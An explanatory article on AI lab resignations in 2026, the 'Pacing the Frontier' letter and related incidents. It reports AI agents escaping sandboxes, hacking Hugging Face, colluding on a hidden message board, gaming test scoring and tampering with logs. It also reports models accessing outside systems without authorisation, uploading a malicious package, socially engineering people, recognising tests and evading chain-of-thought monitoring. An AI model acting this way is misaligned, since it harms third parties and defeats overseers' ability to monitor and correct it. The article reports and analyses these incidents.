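# The AI company resignations of August and September 2026 and their warnings of human extinction

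## The AFP interview and the summer of 2026

On 16 September 2026 the news agency AFP reported that workers at major AI companies had resigned "in recent weeks" with warnings of a threat to human life. The departures that fit this description took place in August and September at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, where several researchers left and warned publicly that AI could escape human control or end human life. Earlier that summer, AI programs had broken out of a test at OpenAI and into another company's computers, and more than 1,100 AI employees had asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow AI development.

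AFP mentioned the resignations in only one sentence. In the English text, which RTL Today published as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), it did not name the workers or their companies, or say how many had resigned. AFP wrote that the threat arises if nobody checks the pace of the technology. The best-known person AFP may have meant is Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, whose resignation had led the previous day's issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but AFP wrote of "workers" in the plural.

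The sentence served as background to an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a 62-year-old professor at the University of Montreal. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. For years he treated catastrophic risks from AI as remote. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, attributed this to motivated reasoning, which he could not keep up after ChatGPT came out. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build trustworthy advanced AI. Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars the day after he spoke to AFP, so he has a stake in an alternative to what the large companies build.

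The interview took place in Montreal on 15 September, according to the photo caption in Boursorama's *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026). Bengio worried most about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He warned of agents able to "get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company". He also feared that an agent might manipulate people by forming a bond with them and persuading them to act in ways that suit the agent, with large consequences for democracies. Further off, AI might no longer need people to get things done in the physical world, and then "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He stressed that this was an extreme, and added that the shutdown of a banking system would already be very serious. The published interview includes no probability or date for the worst case.

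He said that AI, like nuclear weapons, is a problem no country can manage alone. He asked for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, and for time to set them up. AFP noted that political will was uneven. President Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes", while the European Commission planned to invite the companies to talks.

AFP linked Bengio's remarks to the resignations, but nothing it quoted from him refers to them. He appealed to people to resign in October, not in this interview. As evidence, he cited the companies' own statements: "companies are saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control". Two days before the interview appeared, Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) had reported that AI's giants were calling for a slowdown. Le Nouvelliste's *IA : "on perd le contrôle", rencontré en garde le pionnier Yoshua Bengio*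 (2026) gives the remark in French, with "on perd le contrôle" after a comma, so a reader can take the words as the companies' or as his own. He clearly agreed with them, since he went on to say that people like him had long expected this, but the headline presents his observation about the industry as his own verdict.

### The companies and the vocabulary

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The main ones here are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind. A lab trains a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data and gains most of its general ability. Later stages shape what it does with that ability. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.

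Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Training scores only approximate those intentions, so training can reward a model that gets a high score by cheating. The resulting gap between intention and behaviour may stay hidden until the system has more ability or more freedom to act.

Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The researchers worry most about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The early part of this loop already exists. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, recalled that Anthropic had reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. If the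 loop speeds up, a flaw in one generation can pass to the next while people have less and less time to notice it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over the controls to such a process without clear evidence that the system is aligned. The researchers fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems.

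METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and their risks independently of the companies. It investigated the most serious incident of the summer and recruited some of the researchers who left the labs.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. For the test, it switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents still reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, took part. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as fixated on a narrow testing goal and said it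 had found no sign of a wider plan.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the chronology of the breach. AI agents first entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught an agent in its systems. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the first entry. Staff traced the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly announced its part the next day. An internal team had seen some of the same behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not learned of its significance.

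That delay matters more to the question of control than the damage does. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. But OpenAI did not know of the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised, and nobody can restrain a system whose actions they have not noticed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known attack of its kind that autonomous AI agents had designed and carried out.

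In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI's later account mentions only a delay to its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and the quarantine of the research model. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

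OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an outside analysis, which appeared on 26 August alongside the company's own technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In this kind of arrangement, which researchers call embedded assessment, outsiders evaluate a company's models from inside the company, with access to its systems and records.

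They found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox, had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. This is a concrete example of the alignment problem. OpenAI wanted to measure skill at a task, but the agents pursued the score and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

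OpenAI limited the investigation to the week from 7 to 13 July, so the outside investigators examined the central episode but not its origins or last phase. By the company's own account, the first message board dates from May, and between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

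OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, used the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one people get. OpenAI concluded that monitoring and safeguards must keep ahead of capabilities, and that progress should slow where needed, whereas Cotra worried that the next failure might come without notice.

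### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, by agreement or by law. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might then need more time, they argued, but competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone, and the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

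The letter's signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted the option later, with a third party to check that everyone kept to the same rules.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number passed 1,200 on the second. A copy of the first day's list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Across all the companies, 267 people signed anonymously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and Joshua Engels of Google, two researchers who soon left their employers,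 also signed.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduced Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of employees who had signed the letter. Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three together. The staff numbers are rough and include many people who do no research. The share was much higher among the best-known names, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

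The letter does not mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought this far too soft. He imagined engineers disagreeing over whether a bridge had a 2–20% chance of collapse or one above 90%. The authorities would close the bridge at once, he argued, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz conceded some of this but defended the vagueness as deliberate, because it let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same request. The signatories' comments support his point. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race between the labs to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, a third OpenAI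 signatory, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary and only wanted a plan for one.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas in its largest training run up to then. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached it. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models in the same week.

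Some details of the release related directly to the summer's worries. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In July, Nolan had said that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at this level until it could build better controls. OpenAI said it had slowed the release to add safety tests, and it limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Also for the first time, other models had played a significant part in supervising the training, a modest instance of AI helping to build its successor.

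OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company's monitors depend largely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI said Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require, but called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious. A week earlier, the company had named better monitoring of this reasoning among its main responses to the Hugging Face breach. Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September, five days after the release.

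### Timeline, July to 16 September 2026

- **7–13 July:** OpenAI's agents break out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.
- **28 July:** Employees of the frontier labs publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- **5 August:** OpenAI describes the agents' message board at the Black Hat security conference.
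- **August and September:** Joe Benton, Josh Engels and other researchers leave Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs.
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- **14 September:** President Trump dismisses warnings about AI as "hoaxes".
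- **15 September:** AFP interviews Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.
- **16 September:** AFP publishes the interview, with its sentence about the resignations.

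## Jacob Coxon's resignation and his case against the race

Jacob Coxon, a Briton who had studied mathematics, was 27 when he left Anthropic. He specialised in pretraining, which meant making models more capable, while other teams worked on safety. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on projects including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later.

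Coxon announced his resignation on X late on Tuesday 8 September, US time, after giving an interview to the Wall Street Journal. The copy of his first post in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* is dated 9 September, as it was already Wednesday in Europe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, put the announcement on Monday, apparently by mistake, since The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* and most other reports put it on Tuesday. He was leaving the industry altogether, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

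Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own their shares, and Coxon left two months too early. He said in the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He did keep the equity he had earned at OpenAI.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, that he had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety. He found its safety work earnest, but he came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together.

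On 5 October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which gave a fuller account of how Coxon reached his position. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, by the Chinese commentary account 不懂经 (2026), summarises them. Coxon recalled that the work had at first felt much like other mathematical research, and he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Towards the end, he looked at what his colleagues expected of the next models and realised that he might be afraid of them, and that if he wasn't, he would certainly be afraid of the generation after.

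Coxon made his final decision to resign after a conversation with Anthropic's research leadership about the plan for the coming year. He had assumed that society would start to treat superintelligence as a serious problem as it came closer, but some of the people in the conversation no longer counted on regulation arriving in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He decided he did not want to take part.

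### The argument

Coxon set out his case in seven posts, which Queally (2026) reproduced almost in full for the news site Common Dreams. He began by writing that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He said that everyone had watched the progress in each of these areas and that it was not slowing.

Coxon then made the claim that most newspapers quoted, that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He expected readers to suspect a marketing stunt, but wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press, and that he had heard the same people voice them in private.

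How many people believe this, and how strongly, is less clear than his wording suggests. "Could" can mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance, and Coxon gave no probability in the posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own figure above 10% within a decade. Nolan cited a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The fear therefore extends beyond a few people at one company, but the survey polled machine-learning researchers in general, and the figures Nolan quoted have no deadline. The Associated Press, in the report that PBS carried, more cautiously attributed the belief to "some" of the people working on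 AI.

Coxon then asked why people who believe this keep building. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which seems to conflict with what he had just written about the people building AI in general. He may have meant that OpenAI's staff accept the danger in principle without letting it guide their work, or that the belief is most common among senior people, but he did not explain.

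In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first". They believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves, despite the risk. Stanciuc called this a trap. A company that stops alone gives the lead to whichever rival worries least, so even a company that fears the technology has a reason to build it quickly. If every lab reasons this way, they all go faster than any of them would like.

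Coxon argued that haste undermines safety. He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". Oversight takes time because people have to test a model, read its logs, investigate failures and sometimes hold back a release while competitors move ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic were under visible pressure to compete that September. Nolan reported that, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Training began two days after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". If Coxon is right, competition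 will make that increasingly hard.

He also thought that even a careful company should not make this choice for everyone else. He called entering the "endgame", the last stretch before superintelligence, a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Slack is a workplace chat program on which Anthropic's staff have a channel for discussing their models' powerful abilities. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal it was "kind of insane" that this happened on the laptops of engineers in San Francisco and not in a desert bunker, as with the Manhattan Project. That project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a government programme, so he seems to have objected as much to who was deciding as to how fast they were moving.

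Coxon believes that trying to "speedrun alignment", by which he meant solving the control of superintelligence at racing pace, should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. He differs here from many of his former colleagues at Anthropic, who acknowledge the danger but doubt that anyone has a better course to offer.

His own description of the industry gives them some support. If many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, and Anthropic is more responsible, then Anthropic's withdrawal could leave the technology to less responsible developers. Coxon told Axios that the fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" that helped people justify pushing ahead. More importantly, he argued that a lab need not choose between racing and dropping out, because the labs could agree to slow down together. His case therefore depends heavily on whether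 such an agreement is possible.

### Pacing agreements and the appeal to colleagues

Coxon was optimistic about pacing agreements between American labs, writing that the summer's warning shots, such as the Hugging Face attack, had made them more viable. This is presumably because an agreement requires each lab to give up speed in return for protection from a danger that had looked hypothetical to many people until July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon resigned, so the idea had a senior supporter even at the company that Coxon thought took the stakes less seriously.

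Coxon told WIRED, in an interview summarised in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by coordinating restrictions on recursive self-improvement, and that wider international agreements might follow. This fits his argument, since he expects recursive self-improvement to carry AI beyond human control. The restrictions would be hard to define, though. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and other models had helped to supervise the training of Astra, so the labs would have to decide which kinds of help from AI to forbid. Gonzales noted that there is no broad consensus on where to set such limits.

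Coxon was less hopeful about the rest of the world. He did not feel anyone was on track to prevent a global race, and he wrote that preventing it might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban goes well beyond the July letter he had signed, which asked only for help developing the tools for a slowdown. Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon for the Wall Street Journal, said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon and others want the United States, China and other leading economies to agree on a joint slowdown in case AI becomes too powerful. He said this seemed unlikely for now.

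A week before the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause model development until a regulator wrote new rules. In Coxon's first long interview, on 10 September, Megyn Kelly asked him about a connection to the bill and about political motives, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). Unlike the ban in the bill, Coxon's would be temporary, and he raised it only as something that might become necessary.

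Anthropic did not dispute the need for coordination. It told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged the benefits and dangers of AI, and pointed to its research into how models make decisions. It has also argued that legally enforceable mechanisms could help competing developers coordinate. Coxon and the company hold similar views on coordination, but they differ over what a lab should do while no such mechanism exists. Anthropic has chosen to keep developing AI.

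Coxon addressed his last post to researchers at the labs. He asked them to think about what the next few years would feel like, and whether they wanted to start a "superintelligent RL [reinforcement learning] run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He did not tell them to resign, but said they could either put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

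Coxon also did not say what the conditions should be. In the Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he had given the public nothing to act on, with no new legislation to support and no project to shut down. That is a little harsh, since Coxon did propose the pacing agreements and the temporary ban, but he left almost all of the detail to others.

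### "Neither company is acting responsibly"

Coxon's harshest sentence in the thread, written on Tuesday, was "Neither company is acting responsibly." It seems at first to conflict with what he said over the following days. On Wednesday he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety.

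These statements are compatible if he was using two standards. Anthropic does well compared with OpenAI, but he thinks both companies fall short of what the danger calls for, because both are heading for self-improving superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Ramkumar understood him this way, and said on PBS News Hour that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic" but thought competition left the private sector in no position to do this safely. Stanciuc made a similar point. Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but he never called it fake.

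The safety index published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, shows much the same pattern. In the summer 2026 edition, which Gonzales cited, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI had a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety, the category closest to Coxon's complaint. That edition assesses policies and practices using evidence up to 3 June, so it does not cover the July breach.

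Coxon's criticism is stronger in the post than in the interviews. Someone who reads only that neither company is acting responsibly will probably expect a specific failing, such as a skipped test or a suppressed warning, but Coxon did not allege one. He thinks the structure of competition will push even a well-meaning company into worse choices later, and that joining the race is already irresponsible.

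His praise for Anthropic is also limited evidence. He had been there for only four months, and *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, called him "relatively junior". He could easily have missed a compromise in another part of the company.

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a new assessment of its summer incidents, which Gonzales described. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems four times during cybersecurity evaluations, because the test environments were wrongly connected to the open internet. Anthropic discovered the fourth case, from January, only in August, while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also retracted part of its first explanation, conceding that it had been too sure that the models believed they were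 in a simulation.

This shows that a company can work earnestly on safety and still leave serious gaps, which supports Coxon's case without relying on his predictions. It doesn't prove that Anthropic cut corners to keep up with its rivals, since people misconfigure tests for many reasons.

### What he saw and what he expects

Coxon's firsthand account is mostly about his colleagues. They spoke of "crunchtime" and the "endgame", and some described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". In the New York Magazine interview, as 不懂经 retold it, he described Anthropic as a place of constant internal debate. Staff wrote essays arguing their positions, called themselves ants, and readily took on duller, lower-status work for the mission. He said that as long as both were polite, one person could tell another on a video call that they were about to push the world into ruin, and the two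 would go on chatting amiably before hanging up. He thought staying at a lab was also a way of coping with powerlessness, because people who watch the next model in training feel involved and perhaps a little safer.

Coxon's most important technical observation was that models recognise when someone is testing them and reason about it. He told Axios that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Labs rely on tests to judge whether a model is safe. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the lab learns little about how it will behave elsewhere.

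Anthropic's assessment describes a model making the opposite mistake and treating the real world as a test. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Across the incidents, Anthropic found evidence that its models had discounted or misread signs that they were on the real internet. Stronger signs made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, but it mostly stopped when researchers told it outright that its actions were affecting the real internet. In reruns of the exercise, it no longer uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its conduct thus depended on whether it believed the situation was real, and its developers could not assume that it would judge this correctly.

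When Coxon left, researchers still had to give AI systems ideas and directions, and they spent a good deal of effort supervising them. He expects that within a few generations the models may have equally good ideas of their own, so that a researcher would only need to tell a system to do good research and let it run. He fears that once systems can improve themselves, they could advance far enough to refuse commands. Ramkumar said on PBS News Hour that, in the worst case, a system that rejects human orders and can direct drones or robots might conclude that it does not need humans to reach its objectives.

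Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already," meaning the end of 2027, and he thought the world was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios. He did not claim that current models threaten civilisation, and he remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine. His forecast depends on how quickly models take over AI research and whether they then stay under control. Three years in pretraining gave him a good view of how fast capabilities were growing, but less of an advantage in judging whether people will be able to control the results.

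Coxon disclosed very little that was new. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. He published no emails, documents or screenshots. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, pointed out in a comment Forlini quoted that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, since he had revealed no non-public information about their practices. Headline writers at Axios and on Megyn Kelly's website nonetheless called him a whistleblower.

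Coxon's report that senior people are more frightened in private than in public would matter a good deal if outsiders could confirm it, but Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* observed that they cannot. The magazine also treated his account of the two companies' motives as his interpretation. The conversation about Anthropic's plans that he described in October comes closest to a disclosure. The claim rests on his recollection of that single conversation, but if he remembers it correctly, some of those discussing the next year of research had already stopped expecting regulation to arrive in time.

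Coxon gave interviews in the days after his resignation. He told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", given what the chief executives say in public. When WIRED asked what he would do next, he spoke admiringly of "AI 2027" and "AI 2040", two speculative scenarios about the future of AI, and said he might produce similar independent commentary. If AI did not run out of control, he might work for an auditing agency or another outside body that checks on the companies. He described his thinking to New York Magazine as a four-step plan: he did not want to take part, he would resign, he would probably tell people about it, and he had no idea what the fourth step was.

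## Joe Benton, Josh Engels and the other departures

Joe Benton at Anthropic and Josh Engels at Google DeepMind worked on keeping AI models under control, so they know more about whether people will be able to control what the labs build than Coxon, whose job at Anthropic was to make models more capable. Both left in August, before he did, and went to METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. There they could keep studying the risks of the companies' models without working for the companies.

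Benton led a safety research team, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). MATS's *Joe Benton*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists his main subject as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check. Training that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers works only while the raters can tell good work from bad. Once a model writes more code than anyone has time to read, raters can approve work that merely looks right. To get around this, researchers split a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge, for example, or have a second model look for errors in the first one's work, though the second model may have the same blind spots. Whether models can reliably supervise other models had become a practical question by September, when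 OpenAI released Astra after other models had played a significant part in supervising its training.

Engels was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team. He worked on the later stages of training and on stress-testing alignment, which means trying to make a model's good behaviour fail before it fails in real use. Before that, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, he was a doctoral student in Max Tegmark's research group. He worked there on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what a model is computing by examining its internal parts.

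### The order of events

Both men left before Coxon, although International Business Times reported on 11 September that their departures came "days after" Coxon's. Benton wrote in his 11 September essay, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), that he had left two weeks earlier, around 28 August. He had already announced his departure on X on 2 September. That date comes from the post's identifying number, which encodes the time of posting.

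Engels posted his own explanation on X on 12 September, saying he had left three weeks earlier, which would be around 22 August. The fullest account of the post in English is Kanchwala's report for India's Free Press Journal, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

Coxon's resignation therefore cannot have caused the other two. Benton had planned to write about his decision in more detail at some point, but he said the news about Coxon made him want to say more at once. He and Engels also gave interviews to NBC News that week. The three men had left over about two and a half weeks, and two of them had decided to go before Coxon made headlines, but to a newspaper reader it must have looked as if one resignation had set off two more within days.

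### Benton on survival and secrecy

Benton expects that people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any living human "within the next couple of years". These agents might have different drives from the people overseeing them, and abilities that nobody can effectively constrain. "Humanity may not survive this transition," he wrote. He also described an outcome in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity without causing its extinction. He expects something that severe to be possible if progress continues at its present rate and the industry does not give safety a higher priority.

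Much of his reasoning resembles Coxon's, including the claim that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He also described former colleagues as terrified by the systems they are building and trapped in the race Coxon described. This gives some support to Coxon's report of private fear, which outsiders could not confirm, because he worked on safety and knew the safety staff well. However, his account comes from the same company and appeared three days after Coxon's.

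Benton was gentler than Coxon about Anthropic, at least on the surface. He wrote that the problem was not about one particular company, and that many safety researchers he knew wanted to do what was right for the world. But he gave Anthropic little credit for avoiding anything as bad as the Hugging Face attack. He thought it had been partly lucky, and pointed out that its own models had socially engineered people on the internet, manipulating them into helping with the models' tasks. The remark about luck is probably the most damaging in the essay, because Benton had led a safety team at Anthropic. If he is right, the company's better record in the summer is weak evidence of how well its safeguards will hold next time.

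Benton differs from Coxon mainly in what he wants done first. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Benton wrote that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, if it kept progress from reaching the much faster pace the companies are aiming for. He was optimistic that engineers could build the technical tools for this, but thought political will and "legal cover" were missing, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk antitrust liability. Agreements between rivals to limit what they produce are suspect under competition law, whatever the motive, so the pacing agreements Coxon hoped for might need a government's permission first.

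Benton doubted that the political will would appear while people outside the companies could not see what was happening at the frontier. An AI company could undergo an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability driven by AI improving AI, or lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". This is his main reason for going to METR. He wants to show that independent checks are possible, and so change the companies' incentives so that they can address the risks.

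Benton argued that restraint was unlikely unless people could see what was happening, and this is hard to dispute. Legislators can hardly limit the speed of progress if only the companies know what it is. But visibility may not be enough, and Benton never claimed it would be. The Hugging Face breach was about as visible as an AI incident can be, yet in the weeks after it OpenAI released Astra and started training something stronger.

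### Engels on recursive self-improvement

Engels wrote that his decision had surprised some of his friends and family. He had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He left because he believes the stakes are so high.

His argument starts from the companies' plan to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. According to Kanchwala, Engels thinks this could bring enormous benefits if done safely, but that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably safe enough for it. He thinks starting the process with a misaligned system could be catastrophic.

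To support this he listed recent reports of models colluding with one another, hacking into companies, concealing what they had done and socially engineering people. He did not consider the individual incidents especially dangerous, but they worried him as evidence about reliability, because a system that cheats on an ordinary task and hides the fact is a poor choice to build its own successor. This argument is more careful than treating the incidents as early takeover attempts, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a test score. An AI system assigned to train the next model would also be working towards some measure of success, and it might cheat on that too.

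Engels warned of "immense harm" from AI in the next five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'*, 2026). Reports of how likely he thinks this is differ in tone. The Chinese technology site IT之家 says he finds the probability frighteningly high (*谷歌研究员离职警告*, 2026). Kanchwala describes a real chance that is hard to quantify, but high enough for him to call it the world's most pressing problem. The two accounts are compatible, since he could be frightened by the risk without being able to measure it.

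"Immense harm" also covers much more than extinction. Of the three, Coxon and Benton wrote plainly that AI might end human life, while Engels is concerned with systems that people cannot rely on or keep in check. IT之家 reports that he wants to control the pace of development so that capabilities do not outgrow people's ability to understand and manage them. He essentially concludes that more time is needed, and he had signed the July letter asking for tools to provide it.

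At METR he plans to study where misalignment comes from during training, test whether existing safeguards are adequate, and examine whether the industry is on track to solve alignment. The companies study the first two questions themselves, but the third is awkward for them because a lab that concluded the industry was not on track would be arguing against its own plans.

### What METR does inside the companies

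METR can test a model after its release without special permission. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR tested public models for the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. They concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for Benton's idea of holding progress at today's pace, which requires measuring that pace. Tests of public models also miss unreleased ones. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, and nobody outside OpenAI could have tested it beforehand without OpenAI's help.

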